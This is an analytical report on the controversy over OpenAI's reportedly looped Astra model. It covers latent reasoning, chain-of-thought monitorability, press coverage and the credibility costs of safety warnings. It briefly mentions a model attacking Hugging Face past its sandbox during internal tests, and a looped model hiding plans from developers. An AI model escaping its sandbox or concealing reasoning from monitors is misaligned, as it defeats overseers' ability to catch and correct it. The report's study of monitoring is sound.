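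Other outlets simplified the story in a similar way. The day after the release, and two days after Pachocki's correction, Chivers (2026) told readers of Semafor's newsletter in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* that "neuralese" can speed up a model's thinking while making it more opaque. TNW mentioned reports that OpenAI might have deliberately limited visibility into Astra's outputs to make it more capable, but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

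In China, the large news site 凤凰网 put the technique's benefits first. The title of its article, *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), means roughly "OpenAI's new Transformer is a hit: Astra's architecture revealed for the first time". The article opens by reporting fewer thinking tokens and soaring performance, and calls the technique OpenAI's trump card. It then says that Astra's thinking has become completely invisible and that the whole internet is in a panic, before reporting Pachocki's factor of two.

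The rest of the article is closer to a tutorial. It compares an ordinary transformer to a tall building that data can climb only once, and a looped one to a spiral staircase. It also describes the recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues, and a 2025 Google paper in which a block of k layers run L times nearly matched an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. Someone who wanted to build a looped model would learn more from this article than from anything the critics wrote.

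The alarm probably made this story about a clever piece of engineering more exciting, but the writers took the substance from the leak and from published research. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not invented the idea and that the field had studied it for some time. Chinese laboratories already knew about it, since teams at ByteDance, Boss Zhipin and IQuest Research had all released looped models before anyone outside OpenAI knew about Astra's.

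The correction reached the same public later in September, when the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 published *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a full translation of Raschka's article. Its introduction stressed his view that looping doesn't explain Astra's shorter chains of thought. Probably fewer people read this long technical explanation than had read about the trump card.

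### What other developers did next

By early December 2026 there was little public sign that the alarm, the leak or Astra's success had set off a race among other developers to adopt recurrent depth. The clearest new case came from an individual developer, Jason Titus, who released a looped version of Qwen 4 on 4 December. Qwen 4 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had not designed it to loop. *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026) describes running the model's middle 16 layers up to three times. The added parts take up only 22.8 megabytes, and Alibaba's original weights are unchanged.

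Titus presents the project as a way to get more out of a model by letting it compute longer, and mentions neither Astra nor the warnings. Given the timing, Astra may still have inspired him, but if so, the reported design of a famous product is a more likely inspiration than other people's fear of it. In a re-test a few days later, the loop didn't make the model more accurate overall, but it did let the model write about half as much while planning and repairing code. That gives developers a modest reason to try recurrence, but it is slightly worrying for oversight because the model writes less by doing reasoning that no longer appears as text.

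Titus's project matters more because it shows that someone with access to an open-weight model can add a loop later without the original developer's agreement. A promise by the large companies to avoid recurrent depth would therefore not stop others from using it, though the promise would still cover the most capable models, whose weights are not public.

Neither Titus nor anyone else is known to have adopted the method because of the alarm, and nothing comparable to Zawahiri's letter has come to light. No rival frontier developer is known to have publicly renounced the method because of it either.

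Three months is too short to conclude much from this. A company that decided in September to build a looped frontier model would need to test the design at small scale, choose the number of loops, and then complete a training run that can last up to half a year. Its model would probably not appear before the middle of 2027, and the company might not mention the loops even then, since the public learned about Astra's from a leak. Internal documents at three or four companies may already contain the decisions that would show whether anyone was provoked into a race or frightened out of one.

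## Do such warnings cost safety researchers credibility with machine-learning researchers?

Nobody appears to have measured whether warnings about latent reasoning have changed what machine-learning researchers think of the people who issue them. The available evidence consists of public reactions, mostly from September 2026; reporting on how academics regard AI safety as a field; and surveys about safety research in general. Some specialists found the alarm over Astra overblown, and it irritated a few, but there is little sign that anybody stopped listening to the people who raised it.

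### Why specialists might lose patience

Most people who work on latent reasoning are trying to save memory or computing time, and they publish their work. Korbak and colleagues asked frontier developers only to consider the effect on monitorability, but others now ask for much more. At a workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2026, some participants wanted a ban on recurrent architectures. One commenter on *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have*, a forum post that lists neuralese, says employees of AI companies should publicly refuse to work on it. A doctoral student who loops a small model so that it fits on a phone could fairly wonder what is wrong with her work, and why people who don't build such models should decide whether others may.

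An interpretability researcher who attended the workshop as something of an outsider thought chain-of-thought monitoring was useful, and perhaps critical for now, but worried that a community reduced to banning internal computations might be heading for a dead end. The researcher had doubts about the proposed ban but accepted the milder claim that readable reasoning is worth having.

Technical mistakes could also damage safety researchers' credibility. A specialist can check a statement about a model's layers in minutes but can't check whether a future model will plot against its developers, so it is natural to judge the second claim by the first. That is a little unfair, since someone can be unclear about where the loop goes in a model and still be right that overseers need reasoning they can read. Journalists made the most obvious errors about Astra, but an engineer skimming the coverage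 may not have noticed who made them.

A warning can also damage credibility if it seems exaggerated. Anyone who remembers only Greenblatt's line about the "single worst development" and later learns that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's has a reason to discount what he says next.

### Raschka's "debunking"

Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, responded to the leak before Pachocki had given any figure for Astra's depth. In a short note, he complained of hype and offered to "debunk this a bit". He called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and explained that a looped transformer just reuses layers, which doesn't by itself suppress the written chain of thought.

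The explanation is correct, but Raschka was answering The Information, which had reported that the technique obscured some or all of the model's reasoning. He suspected that the journalist had misunderstood the technique or meant a different one. He didn't name any safety researcher or question the field's competence, so his note is good evidence that a specialist found the story overblown, but much weaker evidence of lost trust in the people who reacted to it.

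In his longer article, Raschka argued that shorter written reasoning needn't worry anyone. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and he doubted that anyone was strongly concerned about Sol being less interpretable. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less, just as a well-prepared student needs less scrap paper in a mathematics exam. He acknowledged that OpenAI had reported a drop in Astra's monitorability, but said this didn't show that looping caused it. He thought the only valid concern was that looped models might present fake reasoning more often than ordinary ones, and he knew of no strong evidence that they do.

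Safety researchers are more broadly concerned that people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning learn less when it writes less, even if the model is honest. If ordinary growth in ability also shortens the written reasoning, then loops are less to blame, which is a fair criticism of an alarm about loops, but the model is no easier to monitor. Raschka also concluded that looped transformers perform better for the same computing budget, which is why the critics expected other companies to copy and extend the design.

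A researcher who posts as xuan made a similar objection, that people were updating "way too negatively" about a method the field had known for years. But xuan promised to reconsider if Astra did the equivalent of about a hundred forward passes before writing a token. Pachocki's figure soon supported xuan's guess that the true number was far lower. xuan and the alarmed safety researchers agreed about what would be dangerous but not about how likely it was, which suggests that xuan still took them seriously.

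### Is the chain of thought worth defending?

Some specialists went further and doubted that readable reasoning was ever a sound basis for oversight. In a post on X that he called a very hot take, Achiam wrote that readable reasoning was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He admired the effort to protect it and thought the effort worthwhile. But he thought that strategies that require reasoning to stay legible would eventually fail, and that nobody should take lasting reassurance from them.

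Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is a poor reason to break a useful tool when nothing is ready to replace it. Achiam answered that coordinating everyone around something so brittle was "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety". Shavit disagreed, citing research, much of it by OpenAI, on measuring how far developers can rely on the technique. Gary Marcus accepted that the technique is fragile but thought it insane to abandon it before having something better.

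An OpenAI employee who posts as roon sided with Achiam and predicted that within a year, monitors based on interpretability (the study of models' internal numbers) would be at least as good as monitors that read text. Greenblatt doubted this. Neel Nanda in effect did too when he called the idea that interpretability will make readable reasoning unnecessary "total bullshit". Nanda's view deserves particular weight because he works on interpretability and would have reason to promote it as a replacement.

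These exchanges don't divide neatly between safety researchers and machine-learning researchers. Achiam and Shavit both have ties to OpenAI, and Nanda had signed the 2025 warning. Korbak has also answered the technical criticism directly in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. He argued that researchers overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is because they often test models on tasks that don't require any, where a model can write anything without affecting its answer. He said written reasoning is often quite faithful on tasks that models can't do without it.

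Achiam's criticism could still damage safety researchers' credibility if he is right about the future. Pachocki's essay suggests that written reasoning might stop being informative within a couple of years for reasons unrelated to loops. If that happens, people who told engineers to give up an efficient design to save written reasoning would seem to have defended the wrong thing. Korbak and colleagues are fairly well protected, more so than those who spoke of a red line, because they called the opportunity fragile in their title and advised against firm promises.

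The companies' own conduct hasn't helped the warnings' credibility. After the attack on Hugging Face, an outside researcher asked Korbak why OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the models' reasoning during its internal tests, when it had been publishing research on the technique for well over a year. Korbak replied that the company had mistakenly thought its sandboxing, which is meant to cut a model off from outside systems, was good enough. Machine-learning researchers may well doubt that a safeguard is precious if a company championing it hadn't switched it on.

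### An insular field

How much one exaggerated warning damages safety researchers' credibility depends on what listeners thought beforehand, and many academics began with a low opinion of AI safety. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most of them dismissed alignment research until quite recently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that they considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

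The field's publishing habits explain some of this. Safety researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years often skip peer review because it is slow, and post their findings on LessWrong, a forum where technical work appears alongside posts about transhumanism. Krueger wrote there in 2023 that some established academics conclude that its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident. He also listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

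Researchers in natural language processing have the more specific complaint that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago. The paper takes the risk seriously, but raises the concern that a tight-knit group already convinced of the danger will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

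Krueger and Saphra were talking about alignment research as a whole, and neither mentions latent reasoning, but warnings about latent reasoning fit the stereotype fairly well. They often use "neuralese", a word that researchers in the field rarely use for their own designs, and many of them first appeared on forums or X. During the Astra dispute, roon complained that the safety community organises itself around "thought terminating taboos" and gave neuralese as an example. People who already see safety research as a kind of religion will readily believe that complaint.

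The same article gives reasons to think the stereotype is fading. Saphra says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in academia. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Transformer is not hostile to safety research, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the research Transformer describes.

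### What surveys of machine-learning researchers found

Several surveys have asked machine-learning researchers what they think of safety work. The most recent, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), deliberately included some safety researchers, but most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025 but had collected the answers two years earlier. Grace (2022) reports on its predecessor. *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics* summarises a survey that researchers at Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania carried out in 2019.

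| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published 2025 | 111 of 1,090 | 10% | 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | Broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority |
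| Grace, summer 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 | 17% | 69% wanted society to give safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016 |
| *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics*, autumn 2019 | 524 of 3,030 | 17% | 68% wanted the AI community to give safety higher priority |

So most survey respondents supported safety research well before anyone argued about Astra. The low response rates are a problem, because people who find the subject silly may be less likely to answer an email about it, though Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias. The surveys also define safety differently, so small changes from one to the next mean little.

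Machine-learning researchers can also support safety research, such as work on robust models, without trusting the people who warn about "neuralese". The 2025 survey also suggests that safety researchers and machine-learning researchers often lack a common vocabulary, since only 21% of its respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A warning that assumes familiarity with this basic safety concept will lose many of its intended readers.

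Safety's share of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to one count that used a language model to classify every paper. The 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. This is a rough measure of the field's standing, because the boundary of "safety" is fuzzy and funding attracts authors as well as conviction. Still, the reviewers are machine-learning researchers, and safety papers became a much larger share of what they accepted while public warnings multiplied, which suggests that the field's standing has not collapsed. The warnings may have slowed that growth, but these figures can't show whether they did.

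Detecting a loss of credibility would require asking the same researchers how much they trust particular safety groups before and after an episode like the one in September, and comparing their answers with those of researchers who hadn't heard about it. All four surveys came before Astra, so they can't show how much researchers trusted those groups afterward.

### Famous signatures and the charge against Bengio

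Machine-learning researchers helped write the 2025 warning, so it is hard to claim that outsiders are policing the field. Korbak's co-authors include Pachocki and Legg, as well as Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his part in creating deep learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, has since called the harm to monitoring "a significant con of latent reasoning architectures", at least until interpretability methods catch up. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised that beyond some limit, which it didn't specify, it would not accept further loss of monitoring without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

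Agreement from company leaders should reassure engineers who work for them, but it may do less to reassure academics. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", in which executives talk up the dangers of their products and then present themselves as the responsible people to build them. A professor who shares that view would not count Pachocki's signature in a warning's favor.

Bengio's signature has also caused an argument. In May 2026 he was the fifth of six authors on *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to improve latent reasoning. A commenter on the forum post about future AI features compared the two papers and asked what companies, with much stronger incentives, will do if even a prominent opponent of neuralese isn't firm about it. The commenter was also displeased that the work had appeared at a workshop on self-improving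 AI, under the title *Generative Recursive Reasoning Models*.

GRAM updates a hidden state by applying the same functions to it many times. Earlier models of this type always take the same path from a given starting point. GRAM adds a learned random change at each step, so separate runs can reach different answers, and it can take a majority vote among them. Baek and colleagues tested it on hard Sudoku puzzles, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, graph colouring, and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They compared it mainly with other small recursive models and not with frontier language models. A puzzle solver like this has no readable chain of thought to lose. But Baek and colleagues open their paper by asking how future reasoning systems should carry out long computations, and they offer the method as a design principle for those systems.

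Another commenter replied that a senior academic's name on a paper is weak evidence of what that person believes, because laboratory heads often appear on papers they had little to do with and junior colleagues like to add a prestigious name. The first commenter answered that Bengio also leads LawZero, an AI safety organisation, and that people who want accountability have to treat a signature as evidence of the signer's views.

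The reply is right about how the field works, and a detail of the Ouro paper supports it. The paper labels 30 of its 33 authors, including Bengio, as "core contributors", so the label doesn't single him out. But this is an awkward defence for safety researchers, because much of the 2025 warning's authority also came from its signatures. Still, signing a position paper is a way of endorsing its opinions, whereas a name on a technical paper mostly signals some contribution to the work.

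Bengio may not have contradicted himself. The 2025 paper recommended that companies weigh monitorability before adopting such designs, and it encouraged research on them. That same month he co-authored *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025), which argues that written reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Someone can consistently believe that the chain of thought is useful for monitoring a model even though it explains the model's reasoning poorly, and that universities should study alternatives which companies should hesitate to deploy. Ouro is harder to reconcile with this position than GRAM is. Its developers trained language models on 7.7 trillion tokens and presented looping as a new direction for scaling, which is much closer to what the warning was about.

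A machine-learning researcher who noticed this might conclude that the warning's signatories don't take it very seriously. But the people who complained about Bengio did so on a forum full of safety researchers, and they wanted him to be stricter.

### Whose trust is at stake

Safety researchers have more than one reputation, and the same statement can raise one and lower another. Among colleagues, the risk is often sounding too relaxed. Several people rebuked Achiam for saying that readable reasoning wouldn't last, while the most alarmed posts about Astra spread widely. Someone whose friends and employers all work in AI safety may benefit from a warning that puts engineers off, and may not notice the lost credibility.

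Engineers at the companies seem to have been surprisingly forgiving. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers blamed The Information for causing undue alarm among safety researchers, which suggests they saw the safety researchers as misinformed, not foolish. Kokotajlo could go straight on to asking Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". It probably helped that Korbak, one of the people correcting the alarm, was at OpenAI. Engineers who dislike what they read on X can still ask a colleague who cares about monitoring and knows how the model works.

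Policymakers can't check claims about architecture themselves and depend on others to do it. Dean Ball, a policy specialist at OpenAI, harshly criticized the "false claim" that the company was using neuralese and the panic that followed. Yet he concluded that the government should require independent experts to examine the companies' designs, which many safety researchers also want. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, agreed and added that until such a system exists, people will be left with shouting on social media.

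There was no general loss of interest in warnings about AI in the week after Astra's release. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Fortune (2026) reported that his post passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 had drawn far fewer. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. However, none of this was about latent reasoning, and popularity with the public may even strengthen sceptical academics' suspicions of such warnings.

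Keeping quiet could also damage safety researchers' credibility. If a heavily looped model did serious damage and people learned that safety researchers had foreseen the problem but said nothing for fear of looking silly, legislators and the public would have good reason to ignore their later advice, and engineers might ask why nobody had told them.

The blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues that people are too afraid of crying wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, preventing one attack is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms. That calculation assumes that the villagers keep coming. Suppose instead that ten false alarms halve the chance that anyone responds to the real one. If the flock is worth 100 and each wasted trip is a loss of 1, the villagers lose 10 in trips and, when the wolf does come, another 50 in expected losses from reduced trust, five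 times as much. Ten honest mistakes would still be worth making if the real alarm could not be raised without them.

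## What does research on scientists' advocacy and false alarms predict?

There are no direct measurements of credibility loss from machine learning. The closest evidence comes from studies of how much credibility climate scientists lose when they campaign for policies, and how much weather forecasters lose when their tornado warnings prove false.

### Asking for a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on scientists' advocacy in 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one of six versions of a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. In the most neutral version, he reported a finding about carbon dioxide levels, and in the boldest he called for a specific policy.

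A co-author describes the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Wilson kept his credibility when he urged action on climate change in general, and even when he called for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations. He lost some only when he called for more nuclear power stations, a loss that Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes as slight. Participants' trust in the scientific community barely changed.

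With about 200 people reading each version, the experiment would usually have missed any difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary). The advocacy was also very mild. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but said scientists should not take them as a "green light" to say anything they like.

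The nuclear result suggests that listeners care more about which policy a scientist supports than about whether the scientist supports one. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested this with 2,453 Americans, who read a newspaper piece by the same Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Wilson either only described the danger or also proposed a mild or controversial policy. For flu, the mild policy was a law requiring hand-washing signs, and the controversial one was a law requiring everyone to have a flu shot each year.

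Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about 0.27 standard deviations. This was the only significant loss in eight comparisons. He gained 0.26 to 0.29 points from both severe weather proposals and the mild climate change proposal, and the other four comparisons showed no clear effect. The request by Korbak and colleagues that developers consider monitorability is rather like the proposal for hand-washing signs, while a ban on recurrent architectures is more like the one for compulsory shots.

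People also approve of advocacy when researchers ask them about it directly. In 2021 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published a survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany, which a co-author describes in Scientific American. About 70% or more in each country thought climate scientists should advocate specific policies. Respondents considered a scientist who did this less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. Most climate scientists in a separate survey by Cologna's team also supported advocacy. A later survey of 71,922 people, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), found that majorities in most countries want scientists to engage more in policymaking.

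### Protests, party politics and strong feelings

People can approve of advocacy in principle and still think less of a scientist who practises it. In the first study of *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans each rated two environmental scientists, an activist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians and a non-activist who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a small difference of 0.15 standard deviations. With one rating of each scientist drawn at random, the activist's would be lower about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if activism made no difference. Participants agreed with the two scientists' messages about equally.

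Kotcher's experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size, so the two results don't conflict.

The second study, with 636 people, described an activist scientist arrested for trying to block a freight railway. Participants rated the credibility of this scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for a scientist who only taught and did research. The gap was 0.54 standard deviations, and trust in the activist's whole field was lower by 0.25. The comparison was a little unfair, though, because the other scientist organised a lecture series and answered students' questions with evidence, which would impress readers anyway, and the activist's description included nothing similar. Participants also saw the two side by side, which probably widened the gap.

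Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a news report about a protest against offshore drilling. Some versions mentioned no scientist, some had a scientist who endorsed the protest, and some had one who joined it. Trust in environmental scientists in general was about the same across the versions, and the data were 38 times as likely if the scientist's role had no effect on that trust than if it had one. The evidence about trust in the individual scientist was much weaker. Participants never rated a scientist who stayed out of the protest, so the experiment can't show whether endorsing or joining it lowered trust in that scientist. The scientist's support also didn't make participants more opposed to drilling.

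In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch people a professor's text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the professor slightly more credible when he urged everyone to get rid of their tiles than when he just gave the facts. However, few people feel strongly about garden tiles, and nearly everyone rated him highly in both versions. Readers who worried less about climate change still tended to rate the advocate lower than the neutral author, while worried readers tended to rate him higher.

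Party politics divides readers much more. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. Participants found a strong Republican 39% less credible than a neutral scientist, and a strong Democrat 11% less credible. The penalty was 9% for a moderate Republican and 7% for a moderate Democrat. A second sample of 2,000 people showed the same pattern. Most of the penalty came from supporters of the opposing party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, and Republicans preferred moderately Republican scientists to neutral ones.

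This can be reconciled with Kotcher's result, because participants in that experiment rated all of Wilson's statements as more scientific than political. Scientists seem to lose much less credibility by saying what should be done about a finding than by signalling that they belong to a political party.

An alarmed tone may not hurt a scientist's credibility much either. In *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025), a fictional professor told some readers that he was "extremely scared" about the future. Among 882 Americans, showing emotion did not significantly lower his credibility. But he was frightened of climate change, which most scientists in his field also consider dangerous, while machine-learning researchers have no such agreement about latent reasoning.

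*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of this research, found no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. The review doesn't combine the results into one average effect, as a meta-analysis would. An average might not be very useful anyway, because the effect depends heavily on what the scientist asks for and who is listening.

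### The arithmetic of crying wolf

In all these experiments, the scientist's facts were correct. Scientists who give false warnings may face a different penalty, known as the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to later warnings.

Suppose a listener gives a danger a 10% chance. In 100 such cases, 10 dangers are real and 90 are not. A careful warner sounds the alarm in 90% of the real cases and 10% of the others, giving 9 true alarms and 9 false ones. A listener who hears the alarm should therefore raise the chance of danger to 9/18, or 50%. Now suppose the listener thinks the warner is jumpy and sounds the alarm in half of the cases where there is no danger. The 9 true alarms now come with 45 false ones, so the alarm raises the chance only to 9/54, or about 17%. In general,

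P(danger after an alarm) = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the chance the listener gave the danger beforehand, h is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm, and f is the share of harmless cases that do. The jumpy warner spots real dangers just as well as the careful one, but the listener has less reason to act on what either says if they can't tell the two apart.

Listeners usually can't be sure which kind of warner they are hearing, so they have to judge from past alarms. Suppose a listener at first thinks the two kinds are equally likely, then hears one alarm about a danger they had given a 10% chance. The table shows how that alarm changes their opinion of the warner, and how far a second alarm, about a different danger they had also given a 10% chance, would then move them.

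| What the listener learns about the first alarm | Chance that the warner is jumpy | Chance of danger after a second alarm |
|---|---|---|
| It was true | 50% | 25% |
| Nobody can tell | 75% | 20% |
| It was false | 83% | 19% |

A true alarm doesn't raise trust in the warner here, because the example assumes that careful and jumpy warners are equally good at spotting real dangers. Surprisingly, an alarm that nobody can check (the middle row) lowers trust in the warner nearly as much as one that proves false. The careful warner would sound the alarm in 18 cases out of 100 and the jumpy one in 54, so a listener who thinks danger is unlikely will take an alarm as a sign that the warner is jumpy.

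The result depends on what the listener believed beforehand. After an unresolved alarm, someone who had given the first danger a 50% chance would think the warner 58% likely to be jumpy, instead of 75%. So the same warning about latent reasoning could reasonably lower its author's standing with a sceptical engineer but hardly change it among people who were already worried.

### Tornado warnings

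About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. After allowing for other differences, they found that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more when the local rate was one standard deviation higher. Measuring real deaths and injuries is a strength of the study, but they didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Places with more false alarms might also differ in ways that the analysis missed.

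In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Joseph Ripberger and colleagues surveyed residents of a tornado-prone region. Residents' opinions of the warnings' accuracy partly reflected the actual local record. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical tornado. These findings support each step of the cry-wolf effect, although people don't always act as they say they would.

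Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted on a warning, but did not perceive the rate of false alarms as any higher. If they hadn't noticed the false alarms, it is hard to see how these could have made them cynical. Perhaps people learn to ignore sirens without keeping count, or something else about those counties explains the behaviour.

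*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), contradicts the other studies. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) avoids the problem of comparing different places by using a laboratory experiment. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice.

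These studies make a moderate cry-wolf effect more likely than none, mainly because of the casualty figures. They don't suggest that trust collapses after a few mistakes, since forecasters have been wrong most of the time for decades and many people still take shelter. But sheltering takes a family perhaps half an hour, while a company that gives up an efficient architecture over a false alarm loses far more and may become sceptical sooner.

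### Scoring a near miss

A tornado warning covers a marked area for a short time, so forecasters can soon check whether it was right. Even so, Trainor and colleagues found that people differ widely over what counts as a false alarm. For example, a family who watched a tornado pass just outside the marked area probably won't consider the warning a false alarm, though it may be officially recorded as one.

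The alarm over Astra is much harder to judge, because the answer depends on the test. Critics warned that the model would be harder to oversee than its predecessors, and OpenAI's own safety overview confirmed that it was. Nobody outside the company knows whether recurrent depth was the cause. If the test is whether Astra can reason at great length without writing anything down, Pachocki's figure suggests that the alarm was false. Safety researchers can judge the alarm by the first test, and specialists who found the reaction silly can judge it by the last. Many critics had also qualified their warnings with "if true", which protects them from a charge of error.

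Warnings about technology also differ from warnings about weather because they can prevent what they predict. If OpenAI decided against adding more loops because of the outcry, the unreadable model that critics feared would never appear. Unless the company explained its decision, the critics would look mistaken and lose credibility, even though their warning had worked.

The most serious predictions, such as a heavily looped model hiding a plan from its developers, may take years to test. Until then they belong in the "nobody can tell" row of the table, and sceptics will hold them against the people who made them.

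### From the public to expert peers

Nearly everyone in these studies was a member of the public judging a stranger. *Advocacy*, which reports interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from their credibility with other scientists, who alone can judge whether the work is objective. The experiments measured only credibility with the public.

Members of the public could not check Dr Wilson's claims, so they judged him by his manner, his motives and whether they liked his proposal. Machine-learning researchers can check a claim about looped transformers, so they should be more forgiving than the public of a warning that gets the technical details right, whatever its tone, and less forgiving of one that gets them wrong. These experiments did not test this, because none varied whether the scientist was correct.

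Some experts also have a stake in latent reasoning. In the climate studies, scientists lost the most credibility with people who disliked their proposal or belonged to the other party, and there is no obvious reason why experts would react differently. People who build looped models are therefore likely to react worst to calls for a ban. They are a small part of machine learning, but their cooperation would be the most useful. Safety researchers don't represent a political party, but words like "neuralese" may similarly mark them as members of a camp.

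However, researchers often know one another's work. Someone who has read a colleague's papers for years has less reason to change their opinion of that colleague over one post than a participant who has read only one paragraph about an invented scientist. A single warning should therefore have a smaller effect among peers than in the experiments, at least for authors with a technical record.

Scientists can also exaggerate the risk to their credibility. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty for political posts, and the scientists expected a larger one than the public imposed. They also expected sharing opinions within their own field to improve their reputation slightly. Safety researchers may be overestimating their risk too, though these scientists were predicting how the public would react, not their colleagues.

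Researchers could use the same kind of experiment to measure the effect on peers. They could show conference authors a safety researcher's profile with or without a public warning about latent reasoning, then ask how much weight they would give that person's next paper. They would need about 700 people for each version, or 1,400 in all, to reliably detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. That is feasible, since the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues drew nearly twice as many replies from machine-learning researchers.

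Until someone does this, the sizes of the effects in the climate studies are a poor guide to what safety researchers should expect from their peers. The pattern in those studies is more likely to carry over. An accurate warning that asks for something modest should do little damage to its author's credibility with most machine-learning researchers. Demanding that researchers abandon their own work could do much more damage among those affected, even if every technical claim in the warning is right.

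## Can a warning be worded to reduce both costs?

In the climate experiments, a scientist's credibility depended more on what they asked for than on how alarmed they sounded. Nobody has run a similar experiment on warnings about latent reasoning, or tested whether wording changes developers' interest in a method. Advice on wording therefore rests mostly on judgement, along with a few studies and the reactions to the alarm over Astra.

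Safety researchers have at least five approaches to choose from, and they can combine them. The effects in this table are estimates.

| Approach | Attention drawn to the method | Credibility with engineers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell developers privately | Very little | An engineer can correct mistakes before they spread | Outside pressure and outside checking |
| Defend readable reasoning without naming a method | Little | Few people will object | A clear test of whether a company has complied |
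| Describe adoption as a choice | Much the same as any public warning, with less encouragement to join in | Depends on whether the forecast is honest | A dramatic prediction |
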